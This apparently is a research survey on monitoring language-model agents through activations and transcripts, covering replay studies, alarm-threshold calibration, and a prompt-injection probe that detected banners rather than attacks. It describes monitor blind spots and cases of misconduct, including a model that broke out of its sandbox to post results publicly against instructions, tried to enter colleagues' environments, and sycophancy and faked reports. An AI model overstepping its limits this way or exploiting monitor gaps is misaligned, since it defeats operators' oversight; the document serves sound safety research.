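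Adding or removing a direction takes little compute, so an operator could do it during use to steer a model. Finding a cause is slower because someone has to compare runs with and without the change, at several layers and against random controls.

An NLA would have to write about 5 million tokens to translate every token of a 10,000-token session. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer sessions, and agents' sessions are often much longer. An investigator could use a probe's alarms to choose which tokens to translate.

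Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens before translating them, which would reduce the 10,000 descriptions to about 40. Averaging made a model's invented results easier to find, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. It also made a secret word harder to recover, because the clearest signs of the word were concentrated at the start of the model's turn.

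## Whether activations reveal more than the transcript

Much of the case for activation monitoring rests on the claim that activations give a monitor privileged evidence. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts information as privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. An example would be an intention that the model never writes down. Researchers test the claim by comparing monitors that have internal access with monitors that don't, and some call the gain from access a black-to-white performance boost.

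### Why activations add no information in principle

Let O be everything the text monitor can observe, such as the full transcript so far. Let A be the model's activations, and let Y be what the monitor should predict, such as whether the model will fake a test result. Once the weights θ are fixed, the text determines the activations, so A = f_θ(O). The model picks its words partly at random, but the words it picked are already in the transcript. Gao derives the consequence:

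I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A) = 0

An ideal observer who knows O has uncertainty H(Y | O) about Y. Learning A as well doesn't reduce it, so H(Y | O, A) = H(Y | O), because the observer could already have computed A from O. Any rule for raising alarms from activations can therefore be applied to text by first running the text through the model, so the best possible text monitor does at least as well as the best possible activation monitor.

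Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had made the same argument about probes for grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They showed that the vectors of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does.

Two runs of one model with identical transcripts also have identical activations, apart from small rounding differences. If an agent sincerely reports that its tests passed in one run and lies about it in another, the transcripts must differ somewhere, perhaps in the log it read. If the transcripts were identical, no activation monitor could tell the two runs apart.

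The result holds only if O includes everything that went into the activations. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes may have had an advantage over text monitors that didn't see the system prompt, but an operator could remove that advantage by giving those monitors the prompt.

### Why activations can still help

The ideal observer knows the weights and has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted messages in code to illustrate why limits on computing power matter. In principle the encrypted messages contain the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, yet it makes the plans much easier to predict.

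Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the observer can actually use, such as all linear probes or all text classifiers of a certain size. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty, −log of the probability given to the true answer, that any rule in V achieves when it sees X. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends this to the information that activations add to a baseline the observer already has:

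I_V(A → Y | O) = H_V(Y | O) − H_V(Y | O, A)

Suppose half of an agent's reports are false. The best available text monitor is 80% confident in each verdict and right 80% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.72 bits. If adding activations raises both figures to 90%, the penalty falls to 0.47 bits. The activations add 0.25 bits of usable information, although I(Y; A | O) is still zero.

How much activations add to the transcript depends on the monitor that reads only the transcript. A model may need dozens of layers to work out that a command exceeds its permissions. A linear probe can read that result from the activations, while a small text classifier would have to work it out again. A stronger text monitor might manage that, and one that could run the original model could recover the activations.

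### Replaying the same interaction

The most careful test of how much the original activations matter is *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026). It compares monitors that read a model's activations from its original run with monitors that read the same model's activations as it processes an altered copy of that run.

Their main task was to detect sycophancy. The model read a forum post whose author asked whether they had behaved badly, then answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The researchers ran each case with and without the hint, and kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint. They labelled a case positive if the model gave the other answer without the hint. The visible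 answer therefore agreed with the hint in every case, and the monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed it.

In the second task, an agent decided whether to accept a proposed code change. An injected note in the tool's output claimed that a human had already approved the change. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. The injected note is an outside attack, whereas sycophancy is closer to a fault in the model's own conduct.

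The monitor was a small set of extra weights activated only after the interaction ended. It could use the stored computations from every layer and token, and it gave a yes-or-no output on whether the answer would have changed. To check that such a monitor can read hidden states, the researchers added a random vector to the activations with a positive or negative sign. The monitor learned to identify the sign, which could not be inferred from the text.

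They then trained separate monitors on three kinds of replay, always to predict the label from the original run:

- A paraphrase, with the post reworded by another model. In the agent task, the instructions were reworded and the tool's output was put into a different format.
- A reformatted copy, with the exact words of the conversation packed into a single user message.
- An exact copy of the conversation with an added system prompt explaining that it was a replay.

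The table gives AUROC on the sycophancy task, averaged over five training runs. The first two rows are simpler baselines that use the original run.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor on paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
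| Monitor on reformatted copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on copy with system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run beat the best replay by 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the confidence intervals for its advantage over the two verbatim replays include zero. The advantage is small but not trivial, because there was little room for improvement. For Qwen3-32B, the original run had roughly 3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4% for the best replay, and an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.82.

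The agent task used only the two smaller models, because the larger ones either accepted almost every change or rejected almost every one. The original run scored higher than the best replay by 0.011 for Qwen3-14B and 0.009 for Gemma 4 12B. The gain in F1 was negligible.

The confidence baseline uses one number, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. A weak preference for the hinted answer suggests that the model would have answered differently without the hint. The baseline did nearly as well as the trained monitors on sycophancy, but on the agent task its AUROC was 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.94 for the monitor on the original run. For Gemma 4 12B, the baseline scored 0.82 and the same monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

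Access to the original run mattered more when paraphrasing changed the label, that is, when the model's answer without the hint depended on how the post was worded. These cases made up about 17% of the test cases for Qwen3-14B. Every method did worse on them, and the confidence baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor on the original run had the highest average AUROC for every model, often by a comparatively large margin. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why, but these may be close decisions that a slight change of context can tip, which would make a replay a poorer guide to what happened.

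Original access also helped when the monitor saw only the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. So the advantage doesn't depend on the monitor seeing a run in which the model follows a hint.

The small gap shows that most of the useful signal remains when the same model rereads the conversation in a slightly different context. It doesn't show that a text monitor would do almost as well, because all the monitors in this study read activations, including those used on the replays. When the researchers recomputed the original run's activations from its exact tokens, the monitor performed almost identically to how it did on the live activations, which is consistent with the formal argument. An operator could therefore store transcripts and recompute activations later, as long as the weights were still available.

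### Comparing activations with text

Chan, Yong and Bach found a much larger advantage in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025). They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final answer would be safe. They were predicting compliance with misuse, not detecting a hidden aim of the model. The written reasoning was often misleading. In one case, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then helped anyway.

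Across seven combinations of model and benchmark, a linear probe on activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning had an F1 score 6 to 19 points (out of 100) higher than the best text classifier or language model. In a smaller test with 60 cases, it also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

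The probe's lead was less consistent on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. For the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier scored higher than the probe on this measure, by 61.1 to 54.2 for one and by a negligible margin for the other.

The probe's advantage here is mainly that it can predict whether the answer will be safe before the answer is written, since anyone who waits can read the answer and see. By the end of the chain of thought, the model is about to choose the first words of its answer, so its activations may already reflect a decision to refuse or comply. The probe also worked before any reasoning, with an F1 of about 50 compared with 75 to 80 at the end, but a text monitor that could run the model forward would have the same information.

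Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Reasoning Theater*. They tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to multiple-choice questions from part of their reasoning. On questions that mostly required recall, a probe could identify the answer long before Gemini 2.5 Flash could by reading the text. But cutting off the reasoning and making the original model answer immediately also revealed the answer early. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations gave almost no head start, presumably because the model hadn't yet worked out the answer.

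The best evidence on motives that a model leaves out of its reasoning comes from Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, and excluded cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted whether the hint would change its answer about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. This supports the claim that a motive can be easier to detect in activations than in text, but GPT-5 nano is a weak text monitor, and a stronger or specially trained one might narrow the gap.

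How far probes outperform a text-based baseline can depend as much on the test set as on the baseline. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on one test set, compared with 0.73 for the best simple text classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

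### Whose knowledge the monitor uses

If a model's activations reveal more about its behaviour than the transcript does, they should predict that behaviour better than the activations of another model reading the same text. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on the model's own activations did not consistently outperform probes on other models' activations for the same question.

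However, the models tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that detects whether Llama knows a fact will therefore often be right about Qwen too. On factual questions where the models disagreed, each model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew in later layers, which is consistent with the model retrieving something from its own memory.

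Another problem with methods that translate activations into words is that the translating model can also draw on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, both older than natural language autoencoders, on questions about facts such as a country's currency. Giving the translating model the original text instead of the activations worked as well or better on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, text alone scored 64%, the same as the better translation method, and for Ministral 8B it scored 68% against 61%.

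They then trained a model on facts about invented people, so that only its weights contained the answers. Both translation methods scored zero on these facts. In the reverse test, they trained only the translator on the facts, not the model it was meant to describe. The translator still gave 12% to 50% correct answers, depending on the method and the question. These results show that the translations can be misleading, but they don't show that the activations lack the information. In Denamganaï's hint test, natural language autoencoders missed what a linear probe could detect, and so did two other translation tools.

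In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of such changes from the transcript, with or without tools that read the target model's activations. None of the three tools, which included natural language autoencoders, improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature being changed and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools do help investigators find secrets that researchers have trained into a model.

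### What each comparison holds fixed

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies remove different things from the weaker monitor.

| Study | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oldfield and colleagues | Model, monitor design, labels | Original run or altered replay |
| Chan and colleagues | Reasoning to be judged, labels | Activations or text, and the kind of monitor |
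| Ashuach and colleagues | Questions, labels, probe design | The model's own activations or another model's |
| Li and colleagues | Question, answering model | Activations or input text |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Transcript, predicting model | Whether it can also use activation tools |

Chan and colleagues' text monitors had neither the model's weights nor its computations, so they lacked the most information. Oldfield and colleagues removed only the exact context, which made little difference. Activations can therefore be much more useful than an ordinary text monitor even if the original run is only slightly better than a replay. The failures in the last two rows involve tools that put activations into words, so they are weak evidence against a probe, which needs to learn only one distinction.

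### Cases that would show a real advantage

A convincing test would use cases where the text gives no easy clue to the label. For example, an agent might fail to fix a bug because it can't or because it is underperforming on purpose, and give an equally plausible explanation either way. The text monitor should have the same context and number of labelled examples as the activation monitor, and be strong enough to use them. Researchers would also need to know the true labels, which are hardest to establish for the intentions that matter most. Goodfire's reward-hacking probes caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors missed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a text monitor trained on the same examples would have done.

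Activations have the clearest advantage over the transcript when models differ only in their weights. A text monitor couldn't have told apart the three versions of a model that each concealed a different word, because all three processed the same text. The equation I(Y; A | O) = 0 doesn't apply here because it assumes fixed weights. A developer who suspects that further training has given a model a new hidden aim faces a similar problem, since the old and new versions may produce the same text until the aim affects their behaviour.

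When an operator can rerun the model with part of the prompt changed, the result can be better evidence than monitoring either the activations or the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues got their labels by removing a hint and running the model again, which shows directly whether the hint mattered. But the operator has to know which part of the prompt to change, and can't rerun a long session every time an agent is about to execute a command.

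## Turning a score into an alarm with a known error rate

An operator has to turn a monitor's scores into alarms that people have time to check, whether the monitor reads activations or text. AUROC is a poor guide to whether this is possible because it doesn't reflect how common breakdowns are, which heavily affects the operator's workload. It compares one bad case with one harmless case at a time, so it is the same whether half of all sessions contain a breakdown or only one in a million does.

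### When breakdowns are rare

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a week, and ten of them contain a breakdown. A monitor with 80% recall catches eight. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also raises an alarm on about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, so only one alarm in about 1,250 is correct. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common breakdowns are:

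precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that contain a breakdown, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Cutting F to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms alongside the eight true ones. Precision rises to about 7%, and checking the alarms takes nine hours. For half the alarms to be correct, F would have to be about 0.0008%. These figures are optimistic because they keep recall at 80%, and raising the threshold would usually lower it.

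Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats an example from Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a case, about 99% of the people it flags are healthy. For the same reason, the paper's detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than its builders expected. They would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack. Analysts can review 100 alarms a week, but 10,000 would require a large team or an automated second reader.

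In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues give an artificial example with 100 harmless cases for every attack. The detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but its precision is too low for many security uses. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common flaws in each. One flaw on their list is choosing a threshold on the test data, which makes results look better than an operator could achieve with a threshold fixed in advance.

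### What counts as one alarm

A false-positive rate of 5% could mean 5% of tokens, requests, sessions or tasks. The alarm unit is the one the operator uses to count alarms. The choice matters for agents because a monitor that checks every command has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single session.

If each check on a harmless session has probability p of raising an alarm, it stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the n checks in a session are independent, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

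1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over 20. Keeping that chance at 5% for a ten-check session would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check. Keeping it at 1% for a session of 1,000 checks would require about 0.001% per check.

Checks in the same session are rarely independent, because they use overlapping text. If each of n checks has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole session can range from p, when the checks always agree, to np (capped at 100%), when their false alarms never coincide. Ten checks at 5% could therefore produce a false alarm in 5% to 50% of harmless sessions, and testing more single checks would not narrow that range. The operator has to test whole sessions, by recording the highest score in each harmless session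 and setting the threshold from those highest scores.

Alfano and colleagues calibrated the Iris probe by session because one false alarm can interrupt harmless work. They first set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's help, then shifted both by the same amount until the false-alarm rate for whole sessions met their 5% limit. *ConfGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that help maintain machinery, found that calibrating by time window missed the false-alarm target, while calibrating by a machine's complete record kept every monitor within it.

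### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator can measure the false-positive rate only on a limited sample, so choosing the threshold that 5% of the sample exceeds doesn't guarantee a true rate of 5% or less. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method 1,000 times in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The true rate exceeded 5% in about half of the simulations, because chance differences between the sample and the population are about as likely to make the threshold too low as too high.

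A safer method limits the probability of exceeding the budget. Let α be the budget and δ the acceptable probability of breaking it. The strictest choice puts the threshold at the highest score among m harmless calibration cases, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Now let t be the score that a share α of all harmless cases would exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold is below t, which means that all m calibration cases scored below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the operator needs

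(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. With α and δ both at 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases.

| False-positive budget | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The service with a million sessions would therefore need almost 30,000 sessions known to be harmless before it could be confident of a 0.01% rate. A better probe doesn't reduce this number. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that the same kind of requirement applies even to a score that separates the two classes. The cases also have to be independent, so 30,000 chunks from 50 sessions count as only 50 cases.

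With the minimum number of cases, one odd harmless session could push the threshold above most breakdowns. More cases allow the operator to use a lower-ranked score. If the threshold is the kth lowest of m harmless scores, the probability of breaking the budget is at most

Σⱼ₌ₖᵐ C(m, j)·(1 − α)ʲ·αᵐ⁻ʲ

This is the probability that at least k of the m cases score below t, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. With 100 cases and a 5% budget, the probability is 3.7% for the second-highest score and 11.8% for the third-highest. At 95% confidence, the operator therefore has to use the second-highest score as the threshold, and only one of the 100 calibration cases exceeds it.

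Sample size also limits how low a false-positive rate a test can establish. Some of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for their false-positive rate still extends up to 0.12%, or about 1,200 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

### Conformal risk control

An operator with fewer cases can settle for a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare the high-confidence approach with conformal risk control, which keeps the false-positive rate within budget on average. Their monitor checks each step of an output against a single threshold, and they count an entire output as one unit. Conformal risk control picks the threshold that raises the most alarms while satisfying

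(n/(n + 1))·R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of harmless calibration cases, R̂ is the share of them that would set off an alarm, and ε is the budget. The extra 1/(n + 1) has the same effect as adding one more case and counting it as a false alarm.

With 100 calibration cases and a 5% budget, four can set off an alarm, because (4 + 1)/101 is 4.95%. The high-confidence method allowed only one. This method also requires fewer cases. Even with no false alarms in calibration, 1/(n + 1) must be at most ε, so n must be at least 1/ε − 1. That is 19 cases for a 5% budget and 9,999 for a 0.01% budget.

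The disadvantage is that this guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. In the example with 100 cases, about 44% of those sets would give a true false-positive rate above 5%. An operator usually has only one calibration set and may use its threshold for months, so it is probably worth collecting more cases to get the stronger guarantee.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, using scores from external models rather than activation probes, though the calibration works with any score. False alarms stayed within the set limit. The simple threshold caught failures earlier than a more elaborate statistical test, but that test sometimes caught more of them. Recall was close to 100% when the scoring model had been trained for the task, but below 80% when a general safety classifier scored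 conversations in which people were trying to provoke harmful answers.

They also tried a score that needs no extra computation, based on the probabilities the monitored model had assigned to its own words. On mathematics, at a false-positive rate of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong solutions, while an external model caught more than 90%. Good calibration can keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, but it can't make a weak score detect more failures.

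The same method can limit missed breakdowns instead of false alarms, but it then needs examples of breakdowns. By the formula above, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% of breakdowns would require at least 59 independent examples. Researchers could collect that many cases of reward hacking, but probably not of spontaneous sabotage. The operator would also have to accept however many false alarms resulted.

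The average guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a version for agents in which only complete runs need to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on one another. This is another reason to calibrate by session. The high-confidence guarantee needs the stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from a single distribution. Neither guarantee covers a new group of customers or an updated model.

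### An audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested whether activation monitors with high AUROC could meet these requirements. The study argues that a claim about a monitor is incomplete unless it fixes eight things:

1. Target: what the monitor predicts, such as a property of the input or a future action.
2. Observability: what a monitor without access to activations could see at the same moment.
3. Identity: which cases count as versions of the same thing, so that they don't appear in both calibration and test data.
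4. Timing: when the monitor produces its score, relative to the action.
5. Unit: what the operator counts one alarm against.
6. Comparator: the competing monitor without activations, including the data and computing power it may use.
7. Calibration: the cases and the rule that determine the threshold.
8. Cost: delay, memory, reviewers' time and the harm done by stopping legitimate work.

Gao then separates three levels of claim. The lowest, representation accessibility, requires a probe that ranks new cases well. The next, restricted predictive value, also requires that activations improve on a strong comparator with the same information, by more than chance would explain. The highest, alarm-policy validity, requires a threshold, fixed in advance, that keeps false alarms on new cases within a set limit and catches enough of the bad cases. There must also be enough test cases to judge both.

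The study applied this scheme to four tasks. In the first, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes inputs in McKenzie and colleagues' data. In the second, it had to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, before the model wrote anything. The third used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The fourth used ST-WebAgentBench, and the monitor had to predict whether an agent would fail at a task in customer-management software. None of the four tasks involved detecting a misaligned goal of the model's own.

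Gao set each threshold for 95% confidence. The table gives the false-positive rate and recall on the test cases. "Combined" monitors used both activations and the information available to the comparator.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% budget | Recall, 5% budget | False positives, 10% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
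| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

At the 5% budget, adding activations raised recall from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. But the combined monitors still missed more than a quarter of the cases, despite AUROCs above 0.93. They also fell short of Gao's pass mark of 80% recall, which is a project rule rather than a universal standard.

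The AgentDojo results depend on counting alarms by case, which is unusual. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. At the 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor that averaged activations over the prompt caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Its AUROC of 0.922 isn't directly comparable, because it measures how well the monitor ranked single attempts. With only 38 cases, the monitor's true recall could be as high as about 9%, which would still be very low.

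When Gao reduced the number of attempts from ten to one and recalibrated, recall for the comparator that doesn't use activations rose from 5% to 36% at the same budget. Only 14 cases with an unsafe attempt remained, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, the change suggests that a result for an agent that retries its tasks may not apply to one that tries each task once.

The 10% budget failed in a different way. The threshold for the last-token monitor was set on 100 harmless cases, enough for 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for that monitor and 20.0% for both the combined monitor and the comparator. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of a rate at least that high. Gao kept the model, monitor and threshold the same, so the calibration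 and test tasks probably differed in a way that affected the false-alarm rate.

An overall rate can also hide which users get the false alarms. At the 5% budget, the comparator flagged 2.7% of AgentDojo's harmless cases. Both false alarms were on tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where it flagged 14.3% of harmless cases.

ST-WebAgentBench provided only 23 independent harmless calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-positive budget. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. The study rightly doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

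Gao also found that improving AUROC can be the wrong goal. Training the refusal monitor to rank cases well only at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% budget, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao obtained this exploratory result after seeing the test data. A version designed for the 5% budget reduced recall.

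No monitor met Gao's criteria for the highest level of claim. The monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals reached the middle level. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench monitors reached only the lowest, because activations did not reliably improve on the comparator.

The study has substantial limits. AgentDojo fell two unsafe cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and ST-WebAgentBench fell one harmless test case short. Both experiments used activations from one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. The other two analyses were retrospective. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, though recall at the 5% budget was 70.6% on the unseen ones. Gao didn't measure reviewers' time or the harm from blocking legitimate work. The tasks aren't a random sample, so the study shows that a detector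 can have a high AUROC and still make a poor alarm, but not how often this happens.

### A near-perfect score for the wrong thing

A well-calibrated threshold is of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a probe for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read screenshots, and added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each task. On 20 held-out tasks, the probe distinguished steps with the banner from clean steps with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.998.

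They then replaced the banner's contents but kept its position, size, font and colour. A probe that detected malicious instructions should have scored the new banners much lower.

| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

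The probe scored gibberish as high as an attack, so it had apparently learned mainly to detect a banner with text on it. The 0.718 could mean that it also responded somewhat to the text's meaning, but the researchers used only five harmless instructions.

Hidden injections revealed a different flaw in the test. The probe's AUC was 0.705 when the researchers put the malicious text in the page's underlying code and 0.771 when they put it in a tool's reply. A classifier with no access to the activations or the text scored 1.000 in both cases. It used four numbers: the step number, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is enough to separate attacks from clean steps, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. This classifier isn't a practical detector, since a live monitor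 wouldn't have a clean version for comparison, but it shows that a monitor could pass the test without detecting anything malicious.

*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, which discusses the same result, traces the misreading to the labels. They recorded only whether an injection was present, not whether the agent obeyed it, so the probe could use any difference between pages with and without an injection.

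The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and Li and colleagues added the comparisons with other banners after seeing the 0.998. With only 20 test tasks, the confidence interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe may have had a slight ability to tell attacks from gibberish. Such a probe is still unlikely to work on ordinary web pages. At a threshold that caught 95% of the malicious banners, the probe flagged only 0.5% of clean steps, but it would probably also flag most pages with a harmless text banner, such as a cookie notice.

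Calibrating on clean pages would not reveal this problem, however many pages the operator used. The calibration set also needs harmless cases that closely resemble the bad ones. For a monitor of an agent's own conduct, these might include authorised deletions alongside unauthorised ones, and honest reports of failed tests alongside faked passes.

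## Whether a monitor still works after deployment

An operator sets a monitor's threshold using the model and traffic available at the time. The developer may then retrain the model, and customers may find new uses for it. If nobody labels the new sessions, the monitor could get much worse without any sign of it in the alarm log.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents is one of the clearest examples of activation probes being used live to detect misconduct by the model rather than misuse. In the system OpenAI described in October 2026, the probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further stage of automated investigation. People then respond to what the automated layers find.

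This layered design resembles the two-stage cascades used against misuse. It shares their weakness if each layer checks only what the layer below passes up, because a breakdown that any one layer fails to flag will never be reported to people.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. It can measure recall on the recorded and simulated cases because it knows which ones are failures, but this covers only failures that someone has already noticed or imagined. An audit of current traffic is more likely to find a breakdown that nobody had thought of.

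An earlier episode shows that testing on recorded incidents can miss new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods, which misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

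OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, if it hadn't timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments. An outside reviewer might have judged these more harshly. The model also didn't always repeat its misconduct in the replays, and the set could include only misconduct that someone had noticed the first time.

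A monitor also can't flag sessions it never receives. Researchers from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer and estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the company's strongest models was eligible for monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). They have not evaluated the company's later fixes. If breakdowns were spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor with 80% recall on the sessions it received would catch 60% to 75% of all breakdowns.

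Missing an alignment breakdown doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because monitoring is only one of several defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

Anthropic has a similar reason to monitor activations, since Lindsey reports that its newer models can solve much more without putting their reasoning into words. In its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception, in which case its activations might reveal dangerous behaviour during deployment. Cunningham and colleagues have run probes on live Claude traffic, but to detect requests about weapons. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to study Claude's own conduct before release and after incidents, when there is time for a slower method.

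### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

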